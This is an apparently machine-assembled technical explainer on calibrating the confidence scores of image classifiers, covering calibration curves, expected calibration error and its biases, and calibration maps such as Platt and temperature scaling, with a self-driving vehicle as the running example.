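# Calibrating the confidence scores of perception models: what calibration curves do and do not guarantee

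## Confidence scores and the meaning of calibration

A perception model is a learned model that turns sensor data, usually images, into labels, boxes, masks or distances. Many such models attach a confidence score to each output, which should rise with the chance that the output is correct. Calibrating a model means comparing these scores with its accuracy on labelled data and correcting them accordingly. An image classifier is calibrated if about 70 percent of the labels it scores at 0.7 are correct, about 90 percent of those it scores at 0.9 are correct, and so on.

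Suppose a vehicle has a camera and a classifier that labels each image "no creature", "person" or "animal", the example classes in *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019). The vehicle's software has to act on these labels, but some will be wrong, probably more often in fog or against a low sun. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) argue in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that when a detection network cannot confidently predict whether something blocks the road, the car should rely more on its other sensors for braking. A rule such as "consult the radar when the confidence score is below 0.9" makes sense only if someone knows how often labels with a score of 0.9 are wrong.

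A US investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, concerns a missing warning of this general kind. The system relies on cameras and has a function that should detect poor visibility and alert the driver. In March 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration raised its inquiry into that function to its highest level. According to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, the function failed to give timely warning in nine crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian, and a later update would have affected only three of the nine. Detecting an impaired camera is a different task from scoring each label, but both should provide a timely sign that perception has become unreliable.

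### Where scores come from

The last layer of a neural-network classifier with K classes outputs K real numbers, the logits, written z₁ to z_K. A logit may be negative or very large and has no unit. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(z_j)}$$

If a classifier's logits for "no creature", "person" and "animal" are 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each exponential by their sum, 11.11, gives softmax scores of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier outputs the label with the highest softmax score, here "no creature", and that score, 0.67, usually serves as the confidence score.

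Softmax outputs look like probabilities because softmax turns any set of numbers into positive values that sum to 1. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give a top score of 0.67. Doubling them to 4, 2 and 0 raises the top score to 0.87 without changing the predicted label. Nothing in the formula ties either score to how often the classifier is right.

A model's average confidence score can be far from its accuracy. Guo and colleagues (2017) compared LeNet, a small network from 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes. LeNet's average score closely matched its accuracy, while the ResNet was more accurate but had an average score well above its accuracy. This result does not apply to all large networks. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models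 on eight image tasks and found that classifiers fine-tuned from foundation models (large networks already trained on broad data) were consistently better calibrated than classifiers trained from scratch.

Scores can also come from other methods. An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately for the same task, and its score can be the average of their softmax scores or the extent to which they agree. Dropout sampling imitates an ensemble with a single network by running one image through it many times, switching off a random selection of units on each pass, and measuring how much the outputs vary. Another score is the image's distance from the training data, usually measured in the network's internal representation rather than in raw pixels. Reconstruction loss needs an extra network that learns to compress the training images and rebuild them. This network tends to rebuild unfamiliar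 images badly, so a large error suggests an unfamiliar image. Competency scores combine a classifier's confidence with a measure of familiarity such as reconstruction loss.

Some of these numbers have no natural scale. A distance of 14 or a reconstruction loss of 0.03 means little on its own, and larger values of both go with less familiar images, so confidence should fall as they rise. Support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, have the same scale problem because their raw score is a signed distance from the boundary between two classes. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, remark that converting such a distance into a probability is strictly speaking scaling, not calibration, because there was no probability to correct. Whichever term is used, one has to fit a function, called a calibration map, on labelled data before reading the number as a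 chance of being right. Averaged softmax scores lie between 0 and 1, but they need checking too. Roschewitz and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that an ensemble can be miscalibrated even when each of its members is calibrated.

### The definition

Write S for the confidence score of a prediction. The model is calibrated if, for every value s that the score can take,

$$P(\text{prediction correct} \mid S = s) = s$$

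The vertical bar means "given that". The formula requires that, of all predictions with score s, a fraction s be correct. Guo and colleagues give the example of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, of which we expect 80 to be correct. They add that no practical model meets this condition exactly, and that we cannot compute the left-hand side from a finite set of images, because the score varies continuously and hardly any two images have the same one. People therefore group predictions with similar scores and plot each group's accuracy against its score to get a calibration curve.

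The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting. Meteorologists long credited W. E. Cooke's 1906 work with the first explicit treatment of uncertainty in forecasts, a view that Murphy (1998) qualified in *The early history of probability forecasts*. In 1920 Cleve Hallenbeck grouped 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability. In his table, which Silva Filho and colleagues reprint, rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts of 40 to 49 percent. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, made the same comparison for 85 forecasts and concluded that the forecaster should adjust his scale. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, by the statistician Philip Dawid (1982), gives the usual definition: a forecaster is well calibrated if, for instance, 30 percent of the events to which he gives a probability of 30 percent occur in the long run. Dawid also noted that a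 forecaster who announces the long-term frequency of rain every day meets this definition.

### The model, the score and the single image

A model's overall accuracy, its accuracy at a given score and its chance of success on one image are different quantities, and calibration constrains only the accuracy at a given score. A toy data set in the survey by Silva Filho and colleagues illustrates all three. It has ten instances and three classes, and the classifier always predicts class 1. The classifier gives class 1 a score of 0.9 for four instances, three of which belong to class 1, and a score of 0.6 for the other six, only one of which belongs to class 1.

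The model's overall accuracy is therefore 4 out of 10. Its accuracy is 0.75 at a score of 0.9 and one in six, about 0.17, at a score of 0.6. The classifier is badly overconfident, but its scores can easily be calibrated on these ten instances by replacing 0.9 with 0.75 and 0.6 with 0.17.

But the six instances have different chances of belonging to class 1. Silva Filho and colleagues stipulate the true probability for each set of features, which is 0.5 for two of the instances and 0 for the other four. The corrected score of 0.17 is the average of these probabilities, but it is wrong for every instance. More generally, *Adaptive Cumulative Mass Calibration with Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that even a classifier that is calibrated for its whole list of class probabilities can be far from the true probabilities on a particular input.

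It is also not entirely clear what the chance of success on a single image means. In the toy data, several instances share the same features, so one can count the successes among them. Two camera frames are almost never identical, and any given frame either contains a person or does not. Giving that frame a probability requires imagining a collection of frames that are alike in every relevant respect. Dawid considered the same idea for rain, with a set of days alike in every relevant respect, and doubted that different forecasters would agree on which days belong in the set. Calibration avoids this dispute because checking it requires only scores and outcomes.

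### Top label, single classes and the whole vector

So far the score has been that of the predicted label, but a classifier with three classes outputs three softmax scores, and one can ask of each whether it matches a frequency. Write Y for the true class, Ŷ for the predicted one and p for the vector of all softmax scores. The literature has three main requirements:

- Top-label calibration: P(Y = Ŷ | top score = s) = s. Among predictions whose highest score is s, a fraction s is correct.
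- Class-wise calibration: P(Y = k | p_k = s) = s for every class k. Among images that receive a score of s for "person", a fraction s shows a person, whether or not "person" was the predicted label.
- Full-vector calibration: P(Y = k | p = q) = q_k for every class k and every vector q. Among images that receive the scores (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the classes occur in exactly those proportions.

Top-label calibration is a weak requirement. *Calibration tests in multi-class classification* (2019) explains that, for an output of (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), it ensures only that predictions with a top score of 0.4 are right 40 percent of the time in the long run. It does not constrain the two scores of 0.3. It also pools all labels. If the vehicle's classifier outputs "animal" and "person" equally often at a score of 0.8, and its "animal" predictions are right 90 percent of the time and its "person" predictions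 70 percent, the average is 80 percent and the condition holds.

For a vehicle, the lower scores can matter more than the top one. Vaicenavicius and colleagues compare two outputs that both give "no creature" 0.9, where one gives the remaining 0.1 to "person" and the other gives it to "animal". A check of top-label calibration does not distinguish between them, though a driver would. The survey by Silva Filho and colleagues gives the standard rule for such decisions, which is to act when the probability of the event exceeds the harm of a false alarm divided by the combined harm of a false alarm and a miss. If failing to brake for a person is 99 times as bad as braking for nothing, the car should brake at any probability of a person above 0.01. Applying this rule requires a reliable score for "person" even when the predicted label is "no creature".

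With two classes the three requirements coincide. With more, full-vector calibration implies the other two, and the converse fails. Vaicenavicius and colleagues constructed a classifier with six possible outputs, each equally frequent:

| Scores for classes 1, 2, 3 | Actual frequencies of classes 1, 2, 3 | Top score | Accuracy of the top label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 20%, 20%, 60% | 0.6 | 60% |
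| 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 | 0%, 70%, 30% | 0.6 | 70% |
| 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | 20%, 20%, 60% | 0.6 | 60% |
| 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 40%, 50%, 10% | 0.6 | 50% |
| 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | 70%, 0%, 30% | 0.6 | 70% |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 50%, 40%, 10% | 0.6 | 50% |

The top score is always 0.6 and the last column averages 60 percent, so the top label is calibrated. Class 1 receives a score of 0.1 in the first two rows. It occurs 20 percent of the time in the first row and never in the second, an average of 10 percent. The scores for the other classes also match their average frequencies. Yet when the output is (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), class 2 never occurs, even though its score is 0.1.

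Class-wise calibration does not imply top-label calibration. Silva Filho and colleagues give a counterexample with 40 instances in which every class is calibrated, but only 7 of the 20 predictions with a top score of 0.4 are correct, or 35 percent. This happens because the class-wise check also counts instances where a class scored 0.4 and another class scored 0.6.

Most work settles for top-label calibration, mainly because there isn't enough data to test full-vector calibration. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) proves that the number of samples needed to distinguish a classifier with full-vector calibration from one that is far from it grows exponentially with the number of classes. Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, note that a single calibration curve is enough to check the top label, while class-wise calibration needs at least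 one per class. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) also points out that some classifiers report only their top score.

The terminology varies between papers. Guo and colleagues used "perfect calibration" for what most authors now call confidence calibration or top-label calibration. Resin and colleagues found that other authors use "top-label calibration" for a stricter condition that must hold separately for each predicted label. From here on, "calibrated" on its own means that the top score matches the accuracy of the predicted label, with all labels pooled.

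### Training, calibration and test sets

Checking any of these conditions requires labelled images, which developers divide into separate training, calibration and test sets. They adjust the network's weights on the training set. They then keep the weights fixed and use the calibration set to compare scores with accuracy and fit the calibration map. Finally, they use the test set to measure whether the mapped scores match the accuracy, without adjusting anything.

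Training images are unsuitable for calibration because the network makes more mistakes on new images at the same scores. Training usually minimises the negative log-likelihood, the average of −ln p over the images, where p is the softmax score of the true class. Guo and colleagues observe that once the network labels nearly every training image correctly, training can still reduce this loss by raising the scores. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 on an image cuts its loss from 0.105 to 0.010. The high scores seem justified on the training images, where nearly all the predicted labels are right, so a calibration map fitted there would leave a score of 0.99 roughly unchanged and would not correct for the extra mistakes on new images. In one run on CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues saw the error on test images fall from 29 to 27 percent late in training while the probabilities got worse, as measured by the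 negative log-likelihood on those images.

A calibration map can't be reliably judged on the calibration set used to fit it. Histogram binning, a simple map, sorts the scores into intervals and replaces every score in an interval with the accuracy observed there. The new scores therefore match the accuracy on the calibration images exactly, however few images there are. If an interval has five images and the model is correct on four, the score becomes 0.8 even if the long-run accuracy in that interval is 0.6, and only new images can reveal the error.

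According to Guo and colleagues, the images that developers already hold back for choosing settings such as the learning rate can also serve as the calibration set. With video from a vehicle, it is better to divide the data by journey than by frame, because a test frame recorded a tenth of a second after a training frame shows almost the same scene. All this assumes, as Guo and colleagues do explicitly, that the training, calibration and test sets come from the same distribution. The images that the vehicle later records on the road may come from a different one, and this difference is known as distribution shift.

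## Drawing a calibration curve and measuring its error

A calibration curve shows how a model's accuracy varies with its confidence score on held-out labelled images. The predictions are grouped by score into bins, and each bin is plotted as a point with its mean score on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on the vertical axis. The points of a calibrated model lie close to the diagonal, where accuracy equals score, and those of an overconfident model lie below it. Some papers draw bars instead of points. In *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022), the height of each bar is the bin's accuracy and a red line marks the distance to its mean score.

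Suppose a classifier has labelled 1,000 test images and every top score was at least 0.5. Five bins of width 0.1 give this table:

| Scores | Images | Mean score | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | 95% interval for the accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 100 | 0.55 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.05 | ±0.098 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 100 | 0.65 | 55 | 0.55 | 0.10 | ±0.098 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 150 | 0.75 | 99 | 0.66 | 0.09 | ±0.076 |
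| 0.8 to 0.9 | 200 | 0.85 | 160 | 0.80 | 0.05 | ±0.055 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 450 | 0.97 | 414 | 0.92 | 0.05 | ±0.025 |

The classifier is right on 778 images, an accuracy of 0.778, while its mean score is 0.839. Accuracy is below the mean score in every bin, so all five points lie below the diagonal. The size of the gaps also depends on how the curve is drawn. Some people plot accuracy against the midpoint of the bin and others against its mean score, as Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) note in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*. The midpoint of the top bin is 0.95, so plotting against it would shrink the gap there from 0.05 to 0.03.

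The last column shows how much chance could have moved each accuracy. For an accuracy a measured on n images, the usual approximate 95 percent interval is

$$a \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

In the bin from 0.5 to 0.6, the interval runs from about 0.40 to 0.60. It includes the mean score of 0.55, so the gap of 0.05 may be chance. The top bin has the same gap, but its interval runs only from 0.895 to 0.945 and excludes the mean score of 0.97, so the overconfidence there is unlikely to be chance. The largest gap is 0.10, in the bin from 0.6 to 0.7, where the mean score is just outside the interval. That is weak evidence by itself, because with five bins even a perfectly calibrated classifier has about a 23 percent chance of at least one mean score falling outside its interval. The formula is also unreliable when a bin has few images or hardly any errors. For 20 correct labels out of 20,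 it gives an interval of zero width. An exact binomial interval is safer in these cases.

### Equal widths or equal counts

Most papers use bins of equal width, as in the table. The alternative is to place the boundaries at quantiles of the scores, so that every bin holds the same number of predictions. Sun, Song and Hero (2023) call this uniform-mass binning in *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers*. With 200 images per bin, the lowest bin in the example would cover scores from 0.5 to 0.7, with a mean score of 0.60 and an accuracy of 0.525. Its gap of 0.075 is the average of the gaps in the two equal-width bins it replaces, 0.05 and 0.10. The 450 images scored above 0.9 would fill more than two bins, so the curve could show whether labels scored 0.99 are right more often than labels scored 0.92.

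Extra detail near 1 is usually worth having, because neural networks give most of their predictions high scores. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, found that one or two of the usual 10 to 20 equal-width bins typically contribute most of the measured error. To test how much the choice of bins affects comparisons, they applied several calibration maps to one network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and ranked the maps by measured error with 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 bins. The average correlation between these rankings (1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated) was 0.59 with equal-count bins and 0.37 with equal-width bins. Equal-count bins therefore gave more consistent rankings, but the results still depended a good deal on the number of bins. Nixon and colleagues also note that equal-count bins can become very wide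 where scores are sparse. This may be a problem for a vehicle, because the sparse low scores are often the ones it has to act on.

### Expected and maximum calibration error

The usual summary of a calibration curve is the expected calibration error, or ECE: the average gap between score and accuracy, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. The maximum calibration error, or MCE, is the largest gap. With N predictions in B bins, n_b of them in bin b, and acc(b) and conf(b) for the accuracy and mean score of that bin,

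$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b)-\mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr| \qquad\quad \mathrm{MCE}=\max_{b}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b)-\mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

For the 1,000 images, ECE is 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.15 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.45 × 0.05 = 0.061, and MCE is 0.10. MCE is fragile because the bin with the fewest images can determine it. Three extra images with scores of 0.45 and wrong predicted labels would add a new bin and raise MCE to 0.45, while ECE would hardly change.

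Other measures go by similar names. Some authors square the gaps, average them and take the root, which gives large gaps more weight and yields 0.064 for the table. Others compute the error for each class and average over classes. When Nixon and colleagues applied histogram binning to a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, ECE fell from 0.067 to 0.015, but a version computed class by class fell only from 0.224 to 0.181. ECE missed most of the remaining error because it pools all classes, as histogram binning had done when correcting the scores.

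Nixon and colleagues combined five such choices into 32 measures of calibration error. The choices included the type of bin, squared or absolute gaps, and pooled or separate classes. The team used each measure to rank eight calibration maps on CIFAR-10, and six of the maps came first under at least one measure. Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one fitted number, came first under the standard ECE but fifth when the only change was from equal-width to equal-count bins. A claim that one map calibrates better than another therefore means little without the exact measure.

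### Errors that cancel within a bin

A binned ECE is only an estimate. The quantity of interest is the average gap at each exact score,

$$E\,\bigl|\,P(\text{prediction correct}\mid S)-S\,\bigr|$$

where E stands for the average over all predictions. A bin mixes many exact scores, and if the model is overconfident at some and underconfident at others, the errors cancel before anyone takes the absolute value. With unlimited data, then, a binned ECE can fall below the true value but never exceed it, which *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) derives in one line from the triangle inequality.

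Nixon and colleagues built an extreme example of gaps cancelling within a bin. A classifier gives 450 images a top score of 0.52 and is wrong on all of them, and gives 550 images a top score of 0.58 and is right on all of them. A single bin from 0.5 to 0.6 has an accuracy of 0.55 and a mean score of 0.553, so ECE is 0.003. Splitting that bin at 0.55 gives two bins with gaps of 0.52 and 0.42, which raises ECE to 0.465. In the table of 1,000 images, by contrast, merging all five bins into one would leave ECE at 0.061, because every gap has the same sign.

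Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, showed that the cancellation of errors within a bin matters most for calibration maps whose output varies continuously, such as temperature scaling. They proved that for any choice of bins there are data on which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. Histogram binning avoids the problem because it outputs only a few distinct values, and one can measure accuracy at each.

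They also tested for the effect on VGG16, an ImageNet network that classified 64.3 percent of images correctly. They used 20,000 images to fit Platt scaling, which passes the score through a fitted S-shaped curve, 5,000 to set equal-count bins and 25,000 to measure the error. The error here is the root of the mean squared gap. It was about 0.02 with 15 bins and rose with more bins, and they concluded that the true error was at least twice the 15-bin figure. Their proof is stronger evidence than this experiment, because finer bins also add noise, which can raise the measured error by itself.

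### Why small samples exaggerate the error

A perfectly calibrated classifier has a true ECE of 0, but its measured ECE is nearly always positive, because chance moves each bin's accuracy up or down and the absolute value counts both as error. In a bin of n images with accuracy a, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.8 × √(a(1−a)/n). A calibrated classifier with the mean scores and counts in the table would therefore have a measured ECE of about 0.019 on average. With 100 images instead of 1,000, spread over the bins in the same proportions, the average would be about 0.06, as high as the ECE measured for the overconfident classifier on 1,000 images.

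In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) measured this bias under realistic conditions. The true calibration error of a real network is unknown, so they used simulations. They took the outputs of ten networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and fitted one smooth curve to the distribution of the scores and another to the accuracy at each score. From these curves they could compute the true error exactly and generate any number of simulated test sets. The bias was the difference between the true error and the average measured error, usually taken over 1,000 simulated sets.

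The standard estimate, which uses 15 equal-width bins, was most biased for perfectly calibrated models, where it could be off by 2 percentage points even with 5,000 samples. With 200 samples, a measured error of 12 percent could mean a true error of 5 or 8 percent, depending on how the scores were distributed. Equal-count bins gave less bias than equal-width bins for every binned estimator and data set tested.

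The bias also affects the choice of calibration map. For each of the ten networks, Roelofs and colleagues chose the best of three maps using the standard ECE and again using their fitted curves. The two choices matched for only three networks.

Using too few bins can mask calibration errors, while using too many makes errors appear where there are none. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) argues that an estimate of ECE must account for both problems. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves that squaring the gaps does not remove the bias from using too many bins, but that this bias becomes negligible if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of images. According to *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, the strength of the evidence for a small miscalibration is proportional to the number of images divided by the square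 root of the number of bins. Using four times as many bins therefore requires twice as many images for equally strong evidence, provided that the coarser bins already showed the error.

Dimitriadis and colleagues find that, to estimate the curve itself accurately, the number of equal-count bins should grow with the cube root of the sample size, so it should double when there are eight times as many images. Sun and colleagues found the same rate when histogram binning is used as a calibration map. Neither result gives the right number of bins for a particular data set, because that number also depends on the true curve, which is unknown.

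### Estimators with less bias

One remedy is to subtract the expected effect of chance. On average, scatter in a bin's accuracy adds a(1−a)/n to its squared gap. The debiased estimator, which Kumar and colleagues adopted from meteorology, subtracts a(1−a)/(n−1) from each squared gap before averaging. In the table's lowest bin the correction is 0.0025, equal to the whole squared gap of 0.05². Over all five bins it lowers the root-mean-square error from 0.064 to 0.056. Kumar and colleagues proved that, with this estimator, the number of images needed for a reliable estimate grows with the square root of the number of bins rather than in proportion to it.

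Roelofs and colleagues proposed ECE-sweep, a rule for choosing the number of bins. It starts with two equal-count bins and adds one at a time until accuracy falls from one bin to the next, then uses the last number before that happened. The rule assumes that true accuracy never falls as the score rises, so any fall must be noise. In the comparison of calibration maps, ECE-sweep agreed with the fitted curves for seven of ten networks, against three for the standard ECE. It was also less biased than the debiased estimator for realistic, miscalibrated models, but more biased for perfectly calibrated ones. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses ECE-sweep for all its calibration measurements because ordinary ECE depends so much on the bins.

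*V-ECE* (2026) replaces the bins with a fitted function that predicts accuracy from the score. To estimate an average absolute gap, this function only needs to identify whether the accuracy is above or below each score. Where accuracy is below the score, one averages the score minus the outcome (1 for a correct label, 0 for a wrong one), and where it is above, the outcome minus the score. In the table, accuracy is below the score everywhere, so the estimate is 0.839 − 0.778 = 0.061. If the function picks the wrong side at some scores, the resulting error is proportional to the true gap there, so mistakes where the model is almost calibrated have little effect. However, the function must be fitted on different images from those used for the estimate, which is a drawback when labelled data are scarce.

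### CORP and smooth curves

The methods above improve the estimate of calibration error, but the calibration curve still depends on the choice of bins. When Dimitriadis and colleagues divided the same 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, into 9, 10 or 11 equal-width bins, they got drastically different curves. The curve with 10 bins had a sharp spike at a forecast of about 0.25.

Their alternative, CORP, chooses the bins from the data. It sorts the predictions by score and starts with each in its own bin, with an accuracy of 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. Wherever accuracy falls from one bin to the next, it merges the two, and it repeats this until accuracy never falls. For example, if six predictions in order of score are wrong, right, wrong, wrong, right and right, the second to fourth merge into one bin with an accuracy of 1/3, and the curve rises from 0 to 1/3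 to 1. This procedure, the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, is the standard way to compute isotonic regression, the best-fitting curve that never falls.

In simulations with 1,000 repetitions per setting, CORP estimated the true curve more accurately than fixed or quantile-based bins at every sample size. The simulated forecasts were all calibrated, so the true curve always rose, as the method assumes. According to *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021), if the true accuracy falls as the score rises, the CORP curve runs flat there, so the violation is still visible as a departure from the diagonal. The R package reliabilitydiag implements the method.

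CORP diagrams show either a confidence band around the estimated curve, which indicates where the true curve may lie, or a consistency band around the diagonal, which indicates how far a perfectly calibrated model's curve would deviate by chance. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023), subtitled *The Triptych*, uses consistency bands by default because readers usually want to know whether chance alone could explain a deviation from the diagonal. The two kinds of band can lead to different conclusions in close cases. For the bin from 0.8 to 0.9 in the table, the interval around the observed accuracy of 0.80 extends up to 0.855 and includes the mean score of 0.85. The corresponding interval around 0.85 extends down to 0.801 and just excludes 0.80.

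CORP also has its own measure of miscalibration, based on the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between score and outcome. This measure is how much the Brier score would fall if one replaced each score with the curve's accuracy at that score. In Niamey, it was 0.066 for the leading European weather model and 0.017 for a simple statistical forecast.

Smoothing is another way to avoid bins. *Calibration without labels in multiple testing* (2026) adapts a diagram by Błasiok and Nakkiran in which the accuracy at score t is a weighted average over all predictions, with the most weight on those whose scores are near t. With a smoothing width of 0.1, the smoothed diagram mostly agreed with a binned diagram of the same data.

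Błasiok and Nakkiran's smooth ECE goes with this diagram. It smooths the differences between outcome and score, then averages the absolute values of the smoothed differences. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* explains that the smoothing weights follow a bell curve folded back at 0 and 1, which reduces distortion at the ends of the scale, where a neural network's scores tend to cluster. The review also explains that the user doesn't choose the curve's width. A binary search can find the width that equals the measured error, because a wider curve lets more errors of opposite sign cancel and so lowers that error.

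Smoothing also fixes a defect of the exact ECE, which can change a lot when the scores barely change. Suppose a model gives every image a score of 0.5 and is right on half of them, so its ECE is 0. If the scores of the correct labels fall by 0.001 to 0.499 and those of the wrong labels rise by 0.001 to 0.501, the exact ECE rises to 0.501, while the smooth ECE hardly changes.

On large test sets the choice may matter less. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2024) tested a vision transformer, a recent type of image network, on 40,000 ImageNet images. ECE, an equal-count version and smooth ECE were all 0.094, as expected if most gaps had the same sign. After temperature scaling, however, ECE and smooth ECE were both 0.026, while the equal-count version was 0.055.

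### Testing for miscalibration

Even a calibrated model has a positive measured ECE, so the measured value has to be compared with what chance can produce. One way to do this is to keep the scores and simulate the outcomes, making each prediction correct with a probability equal to its score. Repeating the simulation a few thousand times gives the distribution of ECE under perfect calibration. For the counts and mean scores in the table, this distribution would be centred on 0.019, with a standard deviation of about 0.006. The observed 0.061 is far outside that range, so the classifier is overconfident, even though two of its five bins might not be convincing evidence on their own.

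Failing such a test is stronger evidence of miscalibration than passing it is of good calibration. Roelofs and colleagues simulated models with known errors and allowed false alarms in 5 percent of cases. They needed more than 10,000 samples to detect a miscalibration of 2 percent, and with fewer than 500 they could reliably detect only errors above 10 percent. A finding of "no significant miscalibration" on 300 images of pedestrians at night is therefore weak evidence that the scores are well calibrated.

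### What a published curve should state

A calibration curve should come with its sample size, both in total and per bin, because a gap of 0.05 can be noise in one bin and a clear fault in another. The report should also give the type and number of bins, or the method used instead of binning, the exact formula behind any summary number, and whether the scores are for the top label or for individual classes. If the plot has bands, the report should explain them, since bands around the curve show the uncertainty in the estimate, while bands around the diagonal show how far a calibrated model's curve could deviate by chance. Chidambaram and Ge also recommend reporting a measure such as the negative log-likelihood alongside ECE. When they gave every image the same score, equal to the accuracy on a calibration set, ECE fell to 0.002 while the negative log-likelihood more than doubled.

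The origin of the data matters at least as much. Readers should know where and when the images were recorded, how they were selected, whether any were used to train the model or fit the calibration map, and how many are independent. The intervals in the table assume 1,000 independent images, and Dimitriadis and colleagues attach a similar caveat to their bands. If the images are video frames from ten journeys, one badly lit street can account for dozens of errors, and the intervals are too narrow. Resampling whole journeys instead of single frames gives more realistic intervals, though ten journeys are few even for this method.

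## Fitting a function that turns scores into accuracies

A calibration map corrects the errors that a calibration curve shows. To fit one, developers run the trained model on the calibration set and record each prediction's score s and an outcome y, which is 1 if the predicted label is right and 0 if it is wrong. They then look for the function g whose output g(s) best predicts y, usually by minimising the negative log-likelihood or the mean squared difference between g(s) and y. They freeze g and check it on the test set. If they adjust g after seeing the result, they have used the test images for calibration and need new ones for the next check.

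The score s can be any of those described earlier, including distances and reconstruction losses, though some methods need logits or a score between 0 and 1.

### Platt scaling

John Platt devised his method for support vector machines, whose raw scores are signed distances. It passes the score through an S-shaped logistic curve:

$$g(s)=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-(as+b))}$$

Fitting means finding the slope a and the offset b that minimise the negative log-likelihood on the calibration set. Suppose the score is an image's distance from the training data, and the fitted values are a = −0.5 and b = 5. The estimated accuracy is then 0.95 at a distance of 4, 0.50 at a distance of 10 and 0.12 at a distance of 14.

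This curve is exactly right if the scores of correct and wrong predictions each follow a normal distribution, with the same variance. If the variances differ, the exponent needs an extra term in s². *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) explains this variant, called quadratic scaling. Reconstruction losses are never negative and often have a long upper tail, so taking their logarithm first may bring their distributions closer to normal.

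Platt scaling can also take a softmax score p, either directly or as the logit ln(p/(1−p)). The logit is the better input because a = 1 and b = 0 then leave every score unchanged, so the fit can preserve the scores of a model that is already calibrated. No choice of a and b does this when p itself is the input. CalArena compares calibration maps on nearly 2,000 pairs of a data set and a model. In its largest group, 832 two-class tasks on tabular data, Platt scaling applied directly to p did worse on average than using no map.

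The fit can fail when the calibration set is small. If every correct prediction scores higher than every wrong one, the likelihood keeps improving as a grows, and the curve turns into a step from 0 to 1. To prevent this, Platt replaced the outcomes 1 and 0 with less extreme values before fitting. With eight correct predictions and two wrong ones, 1 becomes 0.9 and 0 becomes 0.25.

### Temperature scaling

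Temperature scaling works on all the logits of a classifier at once. It divides them by a single number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

$$p_k=\frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(z_j/T)}$$

Dividing the logits by a temperature T above 1 lowers the top score towards 1/K, and a T below 1 raises it towards 1. For example, logits of 4, 1 and 0 give a top score of 0.94 at T = 1 and 0.74 at T = 2. Because T is positive, the logits stay in the same order, so the predicted label and the accuracy don't change. Fitting T means minimising the negative log-likelihood, which Guo and colleagues report takes a fraction of a second.

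A single temperature can't correct different errors at different scores. Suppose a classifier with two classes has a top logit that leads the other by 3 on half the images and by 1 on the rest. The softmax scores are 0.95 and 0.73, but the predicted labels are right 80 percent and 70 percent of the time. The first group needs a temperature of 2.16 and the second needs 1.18. The best compromise, about 1.94, gives scores of 0.82 and 0.63. The high scores are now nearly right, but the low ones are further from the accuracy of their group than before.

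The average score in this example is now 0.725, but the accuracy is 0.75. Platt scaling has an offset, and the best value of that offset makes the average output equal the accuracy on the calibration set. Platt scaling applied to the logit lead, with a = 0.27 and b = 0.58, matches the accuracy of both groups exactly.

Ensemble temperature scaling adds some flexibility and still doesn't change the predicted label. It takes a weighted average of the temperature-scaled scores, the original scores and the uniform score 1/K, and fits the weights and T together.

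### Histogram binning

Histogram binning replaces each score with the accuracy observed in its bin. With the 1,000 images tabulated in the previous section as the calibration set, a score of 0.97 would become 0.92, one of 0.85 would become 0.80 and one of 0.65 would become 0.55. The method requires no assumption about the shape of the curve, and it works with scores that are not probabilities, such as distances, where one bin might cover values between 10 and 12.

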